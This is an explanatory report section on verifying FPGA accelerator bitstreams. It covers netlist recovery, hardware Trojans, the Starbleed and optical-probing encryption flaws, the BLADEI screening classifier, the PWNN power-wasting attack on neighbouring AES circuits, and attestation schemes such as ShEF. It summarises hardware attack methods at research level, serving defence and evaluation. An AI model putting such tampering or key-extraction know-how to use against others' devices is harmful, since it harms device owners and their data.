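Once an inspector has the map, turning a bitstream into a netlist is mostly routine. The conversion software reads the truth table of each LUT and writes it as a logic function. It then starts at an output and follows every closed switch to the next piece of wire until it reaches the inputs of other elements. In the toy example, the inspector can tell from the truth table that the LUT computes XOR, and from the switches which two signals it compares.

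This step is harder when a component's default setting leaves all its bits at 0, because a component in use with that setting looks the same in the file as an unused one. The software then has to check the component's connections. A flip-flop whose output leads to three LUTs is probably in use, but a component whose connections are also defaults may remain ambiguous. Ender and colleagues subtract the bitstream of an empty design, which removes the default bits that are set to 1 in every file but cannot resolve the ambiguous cases.

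Hard blocks can also leave gaps in the netlist. These are fixed circuits built into the FPGA for common jobs, such as multiplication, storage or communication with a host. They have many modes, set by their own configuration bits, so a converter that handles only LUTs, flip-flops and switches will leave a gap wherever the design uses a hard block. An accelerator relies on multipliers and memories more than most designs do, so the most important parts of its netlist would be missing.

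A correct netlist is useful even before anyone understands the whole design. In *Highway to HAL*, Wallat, Albartus and colleagues (2019) used one to find watermarks, hidden signatures that let a designer prove ownership of a circuit. The signatures were in LUT entries that could never take effect because one of the LUT's inputs was fixed at 0 or 1, so no test of the circuit's outputs could have revealed them. HAL found them by listing the LUTs with a fixed input and checking their unreachable entries for nonzero values.

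### From gates to a weight loader

A Trojan that does take effect uses ordinary gates in an ordinary way, so finding it requires some understanding of what the gates around it are for. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2017) notes that a recovered netlist lacks descriptive names, the boundaries between modules, and the hierarchy of which module belongs to which. In an accelerator's source code, a block might be named "weight_loader" and sit inside another named "layer_3", but the netlist contains only numbered gates and wires, often hundreds of thousands of them.

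The boundaries between modules are hard to recover because the synthesis tool optimises across them. A six-input LUT has room for several small gates, so the tool may put the last gate of one module and the first gate of the next into the same LUT, which then belongs to both. Placement gives only a partial clue. Related elements tend to be close together to keep the wires short, but a large module may spread across the chip to reach the columns of multipliers and memories.

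In *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, Narayanan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2023) use carry chains as a more reliable starting point. A carry chain is dedicated wiring in AMD's FPGAs that carries a digit from one stage of an addition to the next, as in adding numbers by hand. Design tools use these chains for nearly all additions, subtractions and comparisons. The researchers' software finds each chain and works out the logic that feeds it. If every stage receives the XOR of one bit from each of two numbers, and the first carry is 0, the chain is an adder. If one of the numbers arrives inverted and the first carry is 1, it subtracts. The order of the stages also shows which bit is the most significant, which the synthesis tool discards elsewhere in the circuit.

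Optimisation makes these patterns harder to match. A circuit that adds or subtracts depending on a control signal would contain a separate selector on an ASIC. On an FPGA, the LUTs absorb the selector, so the chain matches neither the pattern for addition nor the one for subtraction. The software therefore looks for a signal that reaches every stage, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and checks each case against its library of known operations.

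On real designs, the software assigned between 34% and 100% of the elements to a known operation or module. The AMD accelerator described earlier has about 127,700 LUTs and flip-flops. If a tool could identify 95% of them, about 6,400 would remain unidentified, roughly twenty times as many as the Trojan added. A recognised element could also be part of a Trojan. The software might correctly label FINN-Tro's trigger as a counter, but an accelerator contains many counters, and the label would not show that this one leads to the logits.

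Some of the blocks an inspector most wants to find in an accelerator are easier to recognise than others. Hundreds of hard multipliers feeding chains of adders probably form the multiplier array, but networks with only a few bits per weight often do their multiplication in LUTs, which leaves no such pattern. A weight loader is harder to identify because it consists of address counters, comparators and connections to memory, and the circuits that load images or store results have similar parts, as does a weight-swapping Trojan.

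*HAL* (Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which netlist analysis does find a Trojan. The HAL tool first located an encryption circuit automatically, then grouped its flip-flops into registers and drew the connections between them. In a sound design, the registers that hold the secret key or the unencrypted text should not connect directly to the output. Here they did, which suggested that a certain input would make the circuit leak its key. An analyst confirmed this by examining the connections by hand.

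The circuit was a standard one, which helped here as it did with the Trojan that VeriChat found. An analyst who knew an accelerator equally well could apply the same reasoning to it. In a FINN design, a path from an inference counter to the final scores would be suspicious, because a correct classifier's answer should not depend on how many images it has already processed. None of this work has tested the idea on an accelerator, and the customer would need a reliable description of the accelerator's architecture to know which connections to expect.

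Karadağ and colleagues find that most research stops at recognising small modules, few studies work out the overall algorithm, and almost none interpret it. Many methods also assume an error-free netlist or an unoptimised design. Some expect the control logic to form a small, separate loop, but in real designs feedback often joins it with the arithmetic in one large loop. In the most complete FPGA example Karadağ and colleagues describe, analysts traced real inputs by hand and used software to simulate the circuit and reproduce its behaviour as a Python program. Speith and colleagues identify this FPGA as the one in the iPhone 7.

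Fyrbiak and colleagues argue that reverse engineering always succeeds with enough resources and that the real question is how many it takes. A company defending an accelerator that it updates every few months would have to repeat much of the analysis for each new design, because a small change in the source code can make the design software place and combine gates differently throughout the chip.

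### What shows without a netlist

An inspector can identify some ready-made blocks in a bitstream without tracing the wiring. Suppliers often sell the same blocks to many customers, and Karadağ and colleagues cite work from 2006 that recognised such blocks by their LUT contents alone. The search has to allow for reordered inputs. A LUT that outputs 1 only when A is 1 and B is 0 has the table 0010, but if the design software swaps the two input wires, the table becomes 0100. Six inputs can be in any of 720 orders, so an inspector can reduce every table to a standard form before comparing it with a library of known blocks.

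Other researchers have trained classifiers on raw bitstreams. Chen and Liu (2020), in *A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method*, first converted the files to images. These methods can confirm that a file contains an encryption core or a multiplier, whether or not the supplier declared it. They would expose a crude substitution, such as a bitstream with no accelerator in it. But they could miss 300 extra elements added to a genuine accelerator, because the file would still contain all the expected blocks.

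### Encryption keeps out inspectors too

All these methods start from an unencrypted bitstream. Vendors offer encryption, so that only a chip holding the secret key can decode the file, and authentication, so that the chip rejects an altered file. According to an AMD application note, encryption protects a design from copying and reverse engineering, while authentication ensures that the file is the one an authorised user created. On the 7-series, turning on encryption also prevents the configuration from being read back through the chip's external ports.

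These features defend well against someone who intercepts a product and replaces its bitstream, but not against a Trojan that was already in the design when the supplier encrypted it. They also stop the customer from looking for such a Trojan. The supplier could give an auditor the unencrypted file, but the auditor would then need evidence that the device loads the same design. Many products have no encryption. Fyrbiak and colleagues noted in 2017 that most low-cost FPGA families did not offer it.

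The protection has also failed repeatedly. In 2020, Ender, Moradi and Paar published a flaw known as Starbleed in Xilinx's 7-series chips. Someone with access to a chip's configuration port could use the chip to decrypt its own bitstream, and could also produce altered bitstreams that the chip accepted as genuine. Decrypting the bitstream of one mid-sized chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes. Xilinx confirmed the flaw and said it could not be fixed without changing the silicon. The 7-series accounted for around 35% of the company's revenue at the time.

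In a statement carried by eeNews Europe's *Starbleed vulnerability revealed in Xilinx FPGAs*, Xilinx said that the only proven way to carry out the attack required close physical access, which would expose a system to many other threats. The researchers, Ender, Moradi and Paar, argued that a remote attack was possible if the configuration port was connected to a microcontroller on a network. The two positions are compatible, since the researchers had not demonstrated a remote attack. National Instruments said in its *Starbleed* notice that its products were unaffected because they did not use the vulnerable feature, presumably the encryption itself.

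Starbleed did not affect the newer UltraScale chips, but they have other weaknesses. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) warns that an attacker can load any bitstream onto a device that checks signatures without also requiring encryption. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* concerns large FPGAs made of several dies in one package. Someone who takes the package apart can read the unencrypted configuration from the connections between the dies.

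Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laboratory that exposes the back of a chip can watch its transistors switch. AMD's February 2026 bulletin, *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus*, confirms that an attacker could recover the unencrypted configuration of a 7-series chip this way. The attack exploits a reliability feature that periodically reads the configuration memory to check for errors. *Leakback CRC*, the paper behind the bulletin, reports that the researchers reconstructed the full netlist but could not recover data that changes while the circuit runs.

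In September, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) described a related weakness in partial reconfiguration, which replaces part of a circuit while the rest keeps working. Some designs decrypt the new part in their own logic and pass it to the chip through an internal port, where an optical probe can read it. The researcher Antonio Saavedra demonstrated this on an Artix-7, and AMD believes other 7-series and Zynq-7000 devices are exposed in principle. In both bulletins, AMD places the attacks outside the threat model for these chips, meaning it never promised protection against them. In the September bulletin, it advises high-risk customers to consider tamper-evident enclosures, or coatings that make the chip hard to reach.

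An inspector with a suitable laboratory might be able to use the same technique to read a bitstream that the supplier refuses to disclose, without the supplier's cooperation or key. The inspector would probably have to remove the chip's packaging, and the customer would still have to understand the netlist.

AMD's next products are meant to close this route. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that the Versal TR devices, announced in November 2026, have a second die bonded to the back of the main one. The second die covers the exposed silicon, monitors for physical attacks and, if removed, prevents the chip from starting. AMD says "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and the first samples are due in the second half of 2027, so no outside laboratory has tested the design. If the second die works as intended, it will also stop an owner from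 inspecting an encrypted design optically.

### Whether the format should stay secret

The vendors' best argument for secrecy is that it protects their customers' designs, which take years to develop and which a competitor could otherwise extract from a product bought in a shop. Licence terms often prohibit bitstream analysis for the same reason. An undocumented format makes it much harder to learn how a design works or to adapt it, although a competitor can still copy an unencrypted file whole and load it onto the same model of chip. The format also makes tampering harder, since an attacker who wants to change a circuit has to find the relevant bits first.

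Determined attackers have already decoded enough of a proprietary bitstream format to tamper with it. In *Interdiction in Practice*, Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2017) altered the bitstream of a commercial, security-certified USB drive so that its encryption became easy to break. An attacker needs to decode only the part of the file they intend to change, while an inspector who wants to rule out a Trojan has to account for all of it, including rarely used components and default settings. Partial knowledge of the format is therefore far more useful to the attacker, and publishing the full format would help the inspector more.

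Ender, Moradi and Paar list other benefits of knowing the format, including open design tools and formal checks of the files that the vendor's software produces. The proof-based defence against the Malicious LUT Trojan, described earlier, was possible on the iCE40 because IceStorm had decoded its bitstream. Authentication depends on the key rather than on a secret format, so an attacker who knew the meaning of every bit still could not forge a file that a sound scheme accepts. Starbleed and the 2024 flaw were failures of the schemes themselves.

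Karadağ and colleagues add that legal restrictions tend to bind only researchers who obey the law. They also point out that a government agency often has to take a contractor's analysis of a chip on trust, because the tools and data are proprietary. In their sample, 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations published their software or data, compared with 19% of the rest. A vendor worried about copying could give the bitstream format to selected auditors under a confidentiality agreement, but customers, like the agency, could not check the auditors' work.

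## Screening bitstreams without decoding them: BLADEI

A customer who cannot turn a bitstream back into a netlist can treat the file as a string of bytes and compare it statistically with files known to contain Trojans. In *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026) built BLADEI (Bitstream-Level Abnormality Detection for Embedded Inference), a classifier that does this on the device just before it loads the file. BLADEI needs no source code, netlist or map of the bitstream format. An owner who already trusts one version of a file can compare hashes, so BLADEI is mainly useful for files that arrive without a trusted version.

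### What BLADEI measures

BLADEI finds the synchronisation word that precedes the configuration data and computes 278 statistics from the bytes. Of these, 256 form a histogram, which gives the share of the file taken up by each possible byte value. The others include the variance, the entropy and the transition rate. Entropy measures how evenly the byte values are spread:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of bytes with value *j*. It is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. The transition rate is the fraction of neighbouring bytes that differ.

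A Trojan might change these numbers because unused parts of a chip appear in the file mostly as zeros. The table shows an invented stretch of eight bytes from an unused part before and after someone adds logic there.

| | Nearly empty region | With added logic |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes (hexadecimal) | 00 00 00 00 3C 00 00 00 | 00 00 96 00 3C 5A 00 00 |
| Share of zeros | 7 in 8 | 5 in 8 |
| Entropy | 0.54 | 1.55 |
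| Transition rate | 2 in 7 | 5 in 7 |

The shift is far smaller over a whole file. At eight bytes per truth table, the 922 LUTs of the largest FINN-Tro Trojan would fill about 7,400 bytes, or 0.19% of a typical 3.86 MB file for the PYNQ-Z1, the board that both projects used. The extra wiring would change more bytes, but rerunning the design software on the same clean circuit also changes bytes. A histogram also ignores byte order, so it is a better measure of how much logic a file contains than of what the logic does.

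To capture the order of the bytes, BLADEI passes a 4,096-byte segment through a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the data to detect recurring local patterns. The researchers hope these patterns include traces of how a Trojan's gates are placed and wired. A final classifier combines the network's output with the 278 statistics and labels the file clean or malicious. A separate random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, uses the statistics to identify the type of design, such as an encryption core or a microcontroller.

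The segment is about a thousandth of the file, so if a Trojan's bits were all in one small area, a segment chosen at random would include them in about one of every 940 files. None of these features would help with an encrypted bitstream, whose bytes look random whatever circuit they describe.

### The score and the speed

Stahle-Smith and colleagues started from 23 designs in Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with and without Trojans. They varied the placement and routing settings to produce 1,383 bitstreams, about 60 per design. The designs cover encryption, communications, microcontrollers, buses, displays and three sets of standard test circuits, but none is a neural network accelerator.

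Stahle-Smith and colleagues report a macro F1-score of 0.91. The F1-score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of alarms that are real and recall *R* is the share of Trojans found. The macro version averages the separate scores for malicious and clean files. On files held back for testing, BLADEI found 127 Trojans and missed 7, a recall of about 95%.

The paper does not report the number of false alarms, but it can be estimated roughly from the other figures. The researchers held back a fifth of the files, or about 277, for testing. If 134 of those contained Trojans, about 143 were clean. An accuracy of 91% implies about 25 errors, of which about 18 would be false alarms, or 13% of the clean files. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between rounds of testing, so the false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 16%.

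Screening one file took 16.4 seconds on the PYNQ-Z1, including 15 seconds to compute the statistics. The researchers propose a circuit that would process one byte per clock cycle. At 100 MHz, it would take 38.6 milliseconds to process an average file, or about 46 with overheads. Both times are projections, because the researchers have not yet built the complete system or measured its power and area.

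Even if computing the statistics became 300 times faster, as projected, the classifier would still need about 1.4 seconds, so the whole process would be only about 11 times faster. Better software might achieve much of the same gain, because the board's 650 MHz processor currently uses about 2,500 clock cycles per byte, far more than counting should require. The proposed circuit would also sit in the FPGA's programmable logic, which a full bitstream overwrites, so it could screen a file during loading only if that file replaces part of the design and leaves the circuit in place.

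### Would it work on an unfamiliar design?

Stahle-Smith and colleagues varied the placement and routing of each design so that the model would not learn the quirks of one layout, but they do not report keeping all variants of a design on the same side of the train-test split. With about 60 variants of each design, an ordinary random split would put about 48 in the training set and 12 in the test set. BLADEI could then score well by recognising infected circuits from its training set.

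The paper's comparison of methods gives some reason to suspect that the classifiers were matching files to their siblings, although it doesn't prove that they were. A single decision tree had an F1-score of 0.90, within the margin of error of BLADEI's 0.91, so the convolutional network added little or nothing measurable. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels a file by finding the most similar files in the training set, scored 0.89. The random forest also identified the type of design almost perfectly, so the statistics contain plenty of information about the host circuit.

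Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much such overlap can inflate a score. They trained classifiers to identify individual Trojan gates in 16 Trust-Hub netlists derived from five host circuits, and varied only how they split the data.

| Data held back for testing | Random forest F1 | XGBoost F1 |
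|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen gates from all netlists | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One complete netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Every version of one host circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

XGBoost is another method based on decision trees. When a whole host circuit was held out of training, the random forest found only 39% of Trojan gates on average. Xiao and colleagues worked with netlists rather than bitstreams, and they caution that five host circuits are too few for a general estimate. BLADEI's score might fall by less or by more in the same test, which would be easy to run on its 23 designs. Without that test, the 0.91 is weak evidence of how well BLADEI would screen a new accelerator from an unknown supplier.

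Stahle-Smith (2025), in *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems*, tested an earlier version of the system on 122 files from just two families, AES encryption and RS232 serial ports, and reported an F1-score of 0.97 and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Naive Bayes, a simple method, scored 0.96 on that collection but 0.58 on BLADEI's later, more varied one. The tasks differ somewhat, because the earlier system sorted files into five classes and BLADEI sorts them into two, but a drop that large suggests that the smaller collection was unusually easy.

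### Are the benchmark Trojans real?

The labels may also be unreliable. *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) examined 83 of Trust-Hub's 106 designs and checked whether each one works as specified, does something malicious, stays hidden, and survives synthesis. Only three designs met all four criteria.

One failure was AES-T800, an encryption circuit designed to leak its key after receiving four particular inputs in sequence. It did so when Krieg simulated the source code, but after synthesis the trigger fired as soon as the circuit left reset, without the sequence. The key was meant to leak through an extra output that the buyer would have to connect. If nobody connected it, the synthesis tool could remove the entire Trojan as unused logic. Krieg judged that 22 of the 28 AES designs would not survive synthesis, and he could see no malicious purpose in the other six. For the designs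 supplied as netlists, he used a solver to look for inputs that would activate the triggers, and in almost all cases it found none.

Krieg's standard is stricter than a bitstream screen requires. For example, he counts untidy indentation in the source code as a failure to stay hidden, but indentation doesn't affect the bitstream. He also relied mostly on the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, whereas Stahle-Smith and colleagues used AMD's Vivado, which may keep or discard different logic. They may also have repaired some of the designs when they adapted them for their board.

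The BLADEI paper does not report a check of which Trojans were still present in the finished files, although it cites Krieg's paper. If a Trojan had vanished, the file labelled malicious would describe a harmless circuit, and flagging it would still count as a correct detection. A Trojan that survived along with its extra modules and ports would probably be larger than one built by a careful attacker. FINN-Tro would make a better test because it has been shown to work on the same board.

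### One real alarm in 950

As with AI review of source code, most alarms would be false even if BLADEI performed as well on new designs as on its benchmarks. Suppose that one file in 10,000 contains a Trojan, and that BLADEI finds 95% of Trojans and flags 9% of clean files, the low end of the range estimated above. Screening 10,000 files would produce about 900 false alarms and an average of 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 950 would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 13%, about one in 1,370 would be real.

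An alarm still multiplies the odds of a Trojan by 95/9, or about 10.6, but that is too little to act on if only one bitstream in 10,000 contains a Trojan. If the owner already had reason to suspect a supplier and put the chance of a Trojan at one in 100, about one alarm in ten would be real, and recovering the netlists of the flagged files might be worth the expense. A pass would lower the chance of a Trojan from one in 10,000 to about one in 180,000, but only for Trojans that resemble those in the training data.

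For half the alarms to be real at the original rate, BLADEI could flag no more than one clean file in about 10,500. Demonstrating such a low false-alarm rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 31,600 clean files with no false alarms, which is 23 times the size of the whole collection.

### What rule-based checkers catch

Cloud providers that rent out FPGAs instead check designs for specific dangerous structures. *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) describes the checks on Amazon's F1 service. Customers submit a netlist and Amazon generates the bitstream, so Amazon doesn't have to decode it. Amazon checks for tampering with the design file, unfinished wiring, timing violations, attempts to read the chip's identity number, and combinational loops, in which a signal returns to its starting point without passing through a flip-flop.

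The simplest combinational loop is a ring oscillator, a LUT that inverts its own output and so switches between 0 and 1 billions of times a second. An attacker who fills a chip with ring oscillators can draw enough current to crash it, or to lower the voltage until neighbouring circuits make errors. Amazon's checks catch basic ring oscillators, but La and colleagues got other high-power designs past them, and one that required 369 watts crashed an F1 machine immediately. Crashed machines were unavailable for periods ranging from about one hour to more than 200 hours. The researchers proposed additional rules and extended FPGADefender, which scans bitstreams for known malicious structures.

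In *Neighbors From Hell*, Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020) disturbed a neighbouring circuit without combinational loops. They used clock gating, a standard way to save power by stopping the clock to idle parts of a chip, so a rule against it would reject many legitimate designs.

Learned classifiers may catch variants that no rule covers. *Learning Malicious Circuits in FPGA Bitstreams* (Elnaggar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2023) applied machine learning to bitstreams for shared FPGAs, and Stahle-Smith built on that work for smaller devices. An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Detection of Malicious FPGA Bitstreams using CNN-Based Learning* (Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty, 2022), converted 95 clean and 80 malicious bitstreams to images and trained a convolutional network on them. The network caught 97.08% of the malicious bitstreams, including oscillators without loops, and flagged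 4.29% of the clean ones.

Those figures are better than BLADEI's, but Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty set an easier task. An attacker who wants to crash a chip needs a great many oscillators, which leave a repeated pattern across much of the file. A Trojan that changes a classifier's answer needs only a few hundred elements, and the 2022 study included none of that kind.

### PWNN, an accelerator that disturbs its neighbours

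All these screens rely on a harmful circuit looking different from a harmless one. *PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a counterexample, a power-wasting neural network. It is a small accelerator, generated with the standard FINN software, for a network whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. On ordinary inputs it behaves like any other accelerator of its type. When two specially prepared images are alternated, an unusually large number of its internal bits flip each time the image changes.

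The power a circuit uses for switching is roughly V²fC, where V is the supply voltage, f is the switching frequency, and C is the capacitance being charged. A sudden burst of switching therefore draws more power and makes the voltage dip across the chip. Signals in a neighbouring circuit then travel more slowly, and a flip-flop may store a value before the correct one arrives. On a PYNQ-Z2 board, an AES encryption circuit next to the accelerator made errors in 19.5% of encryptions. Xu and colleagues needed an average of 2.85 seconds to collect enough faulty outputs to work out the secret key. With five accelerators on a larger chip, they needed about 0.6 seconds.

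The design passed AMD's standard rule checks. A structural screen strict enough to reject it would probably also reject legitimate accelerators of the same kind. The prepared images are not in the bitstream, and the owner of an accelerator can often load new weights after configuration, so the same bitstream can be harmless for one customer and harmful for another. Neither BLADEI nor an inspector with a complete netlist could distinguish the two cases.

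Xu and colleagues go further and call detection of such networks in the cloud "practically infeasible", but they tested only AMD's rule checks, not a bitstream scanner or a learned classifier. Their set-up also included a controller not found in a standard FINN accelerator, which stores the two images and alternates between them. A screen might learn to flag that controller, though an honest designer could have reasons to build something similar.

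The attack also requires the victim's circuit to share a chip with the attacker's. Xu and colleagues cite Amazon's F2 service as an example of a shared environment, but *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) notes that F1 and F2 still give each FPGA to one customer at a time. For now, the risk is more immediate in a product whose owner puts one supplier's accelerator on the same chip as another supplier's encryption circuit.

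A neural network may tolerate an attacker circuit on the same FPGA better than an encryption circuit does. Boutros and colleagues ran an image classifier beside their strongest attacker circuit on an Intel FPGA. The classifier lost no accuracy at its normal clock speed, or even at 1.18 to 1.31 times that speed. Their attacker circuits and chip differed from PWNN's, so their result does not rule out damage from PWNN.

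Xu and colleagues recommend monitoring the chip's voltage while it runs, because PWNN becomes harmful only when it receives particular data. La and colleagues had ranked monitoring below scanning because their designs could raise power demand within a few nanoseconds, faster than any monitor could respond. Scanning is still the better defence against those designs, since it can stop them from being loaded, but it offers little protection against an accelerator whose file is indistinguishable from that of a benign one.

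## Attesting what is loaded on an FPGA or a fixed chip

Screening a bitstream is of little use if the device then loads a different file. An owner whose FPGA is in a car or someone else's data centre cannot watch it start up, so engineers use attestation, in which the device sends a signed report of what it has loaded. A remote verifier compares the measurements in the report, which are cryptographic hashes of code or configuration, with expected values. Every such scheme has a root of trust, a component that the verifier must assume has not been compromised because nothing else in the system checks it.

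### ShEF, step by step

*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) presents an attestation scheme for FPGAs that customers rent from a cloud provider. A supplier designs the accelerator, and a customer runs it on sensitive data. The attacker may control the provider's computers, handle the chip physically, and even control the Shell, a permanent circuit that the provider keeps on the FPGA to connect the accelerator to the outside.

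The chip's manufacturer first burns a secret key into each chip. It also places a private signing key in the chip's firmware, publishes the public key that matches the signing key, and encrypts the firmware with the secret key. At start-up, unalterable code on the chip decrypts the firmware. The firmware then hashes the Security Kernel, a small program that will load the accelerator. It derives a pair of attestation keys from that hash and the signing key, and signs a certificate that ties them to this chip and this kernel. The kernel receives the attestation keys but never the chip's signing key.

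The supplier acts as the verifier and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The kernel reads the encrypted accelerator bitstream, hashes it, and signs a report containing the nonce, the bitstream's hash, its own hash and the certificate. The supplier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's published key, the kernel's hash against a public list, and the bitstream's hash against the version it released. If everything matches, the supplier sends the decryption key. The kernel decrypts the bitstream in on-chip memory, loads the accelerator, and keeps monitoring the programming and debugging ports.

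| Step | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|
| Sign with a key unique to the chip | A program on an ordinary computer imitates an FPGA |
| Hash the kernel before running it | The attacker installs a kernel that reports false hashes |
| Include a fresh nonce | The attacker replays a report from before the tampering |
| Hash the encrypted accelerator | The provider substitutes a different accelerator |
| Withhold the bitstream key until the checks pass | Someone decrypts the accelerator on an unapproved system |
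| Watch the ports afterwards | Someone changes the circuit after the report |

With a random 128-bit nonce, an attacker who had recorded a billion old reports would have about one chance in 3 × 10^29 of holding one that matches a new request.

Zhao and colleagues tested the start-up process on an Ultra96, a small local board, because they were not allowed to deploy it on Amazon's service. The process took 5.1 seconds from power-on to loading the bitstream, whereas cloud machines commonly take more than 40 seconds to start. In a real deployment, the manufacturer would have to install and publish the keys, and the cloud provider would have to adopt the kernel.

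ShEF also surrounds the accelerator with a circuit called the Shield, which encrypts and authenticates all data in external memory. Attestation at start-up would miss an intruder who later alters a model's weights in memory, as in Eclypsium's attack, but the Shield would detect the same tampering on an FPGA. This protection adds far more overhead than the attestation. An accelerator running LeNet, a small digit classifier, took 3.2 to 3.8 times as long with the Shield, or 2.3 times as long with a faster authentication method. A single convolutional layer took 1.2 to 1.35 times as long. The largest Shield used 11% of the chip's LUTs.

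With ShEF, the customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider's staff, software or Shell. According to Zhao and colleagues, the customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer and supply chain, the accelerator's supplier, and the tools that generated the bitstream. The customer depends especially on the supplier, because the supplier compares the report with a hash of its own file and encrypts that file so that the customer cannot examine it. If the supplier hid a Trojan in the accelerator, every check in the protocol would pass. The chip's own security mechanisms can also fail. *JustSTART* (2024) showed a way around signature checking on the UltraScale and UltraScale+ families, and ShEF uses UltraScale+.

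### Newer designs and what they cost

Later designs mostly use chips that combine an FPGA with an ordinary Arm processor. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the processor for attestation. A signed start-up program hashes the rest of the system, including the bitstream, and signs a report with the device's key. It then blocks access to that key before any application runs. A remote user sends a newly generated public key as the challenge, which prevents replay and sets up an encrypted channel. Only software in the processor's protected mode can reconfigure the FPGA afterwards.

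This added 41.65 milliseconds to a start-up of 2.13 seconds, or just under 2%, and did not measurably slow an image-filtering accelerator. The comparison excludes the overhead of routing data through the protected mode, which Shen and colleagues regard as unavoidable with or without their design. They also verified the protocol with ProVerif, an automated tool that can find flaws in an exchange of messages but not in the accelerator itself.

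Shen and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that loads a bitstream with an extra channel for leaking images. The user rejects the bitstream because its hash differs from the clean version's. The user must already know the clean version's hash, and Shen and colleagues assume that the developer is honest and the application itself leaks nothing.

*Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023) takes a more local approach, in which the device hashes each encrypted bitstream and compares it with a signed value before loading. Mao and Chang (2025), in *TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM*, add a record that the user can check later. They use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component that stores measurements in special registers. Software can't overwrite such a register, only extend it:

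new value = H(old value ‖ measurement),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If someone loads accelerator A and then B, the register ends with a different value than if they load B and then A, or only B. An intruder who briefly loads a malicious accelerator through the recorded route therefore cannot erase the trace by reloading the genuine one.

Mao and Chang run the TPM as software on the user's own machine, so the cloud provider does not control it. The TPM records each accelerator the user loads and the inputs and outputs of each run. Common TPM commands took 82 to 683 milliseconds, compared with 38 to 78 without the encrypted link to the FPGA. The design uses 716 LUTs, or 0.21% of the chip, for a circuit that only identifies the chip. Mao and Chang list 15,573 LUTs for ShEF, whose logic also encrypts the accelerator's data. They also exclude physical attacks from their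 threat model, which ShEF tries to withstand.

*Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (Papalamprou, Fotos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attestation protocol for mobile networks that replaces the usual signature and key-exchange algorithms with ones meant to resist quantum computers. The best combination took about 2% longer than the same protocol with conventional algorithms, so the 2% excludes the time that attestation itself adds. On the larger of the two boards, loading the encryption circuit that the protocol needs took about 3.8 seconds alone.

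| Design | Who supplies the expected value | Reported time | FPGA logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShEF | The accelerator's supplier | 5.1 s for the whole start-up | Up to 11% of LUTs, to protect data |
| T-Edge | The user, who must already know it | 42 ms added to start-up | None |
| TPM-based | The user, from their own copy | 82–683 ms per common command | 0.21% of LUTs |
| Post-quantum | The application and infrastructure providers | About 2% over conventional algorithms | 9% or 15% of LUTs |

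Papalamprou and colleagues say that their protocol also exposes a malicious FPGA operator. This is doubtful, because the operator generates the signing key and supplies the reference values for its own equipment. A dishonest operator could sign a false report or register an infected attestation service as the correct one. The design stores every result on a blockchain, which makes the record hard to alter later but does not prevent false results from being recorded.

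### Reading the configuration back

All of these designs hash a file before it configures the FPGA, so they depend on a separate safeguard to prevent later changes. Readback instead reads the configuration memory of a device in use. Webb (2006), in *Methods for Securing the Integrity of FPGA Configurations*, built an early version in which a circuit on the chip repeatedly reads the configuration, hashes it in sections and compares the results with stored hashes. Smaller sections are quicker to repair but require more stored hashes. Webb chose sections that take 401 microseconds to rewrite and used 21,504 bits of storage, enough for 168 128-bit hashes.

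A remote verifier cannot simply rely on such a checker, since the attacker may have altered it too. *SACHa* (Vliegen, Rabbani and colleagues, 2019) proposed a circuit that attests the entire FPGA, including itself, without a separate tamper-resistant chip. A small fixed part of the FPGA reads back the whole configuration memory and computes a message authentication code (MAC), a hash that depends on a secret key. The verifier knows the key and the expected contents, so it can compute the same MAC and compare the two. Including a fresh nonce prevents the device from replaying an old answer.

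An altered fixed part could still return the correct MAC if it had a copy of the expected contents. To leave no room for a copy, the verifier sends enough data to fill all of the configuration memory outside the fixed part, and the correct MAC depends on every bit. Hidden logic in that memory would displace some of the verifier's data, and the device could no longer compute the MAC unless it had kept the missing data elsewhere.

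This argument holds only if the device cannot regenerate the displaced data. Unused parts of an FPGA normally contain mostly zeros, which take no storage to reproduce, so the verifier has to fill them with unpredictable values. Random truth tables are harmless if nothing uses their outputs, but random wiring is unsafe because it could connect two outputs that drive opposite values. *GRACIDIT* (2026), a study of wiring delays on UltraScale+ chips, confines its configuration experiments to isolated regions to avoid disturbing the device.

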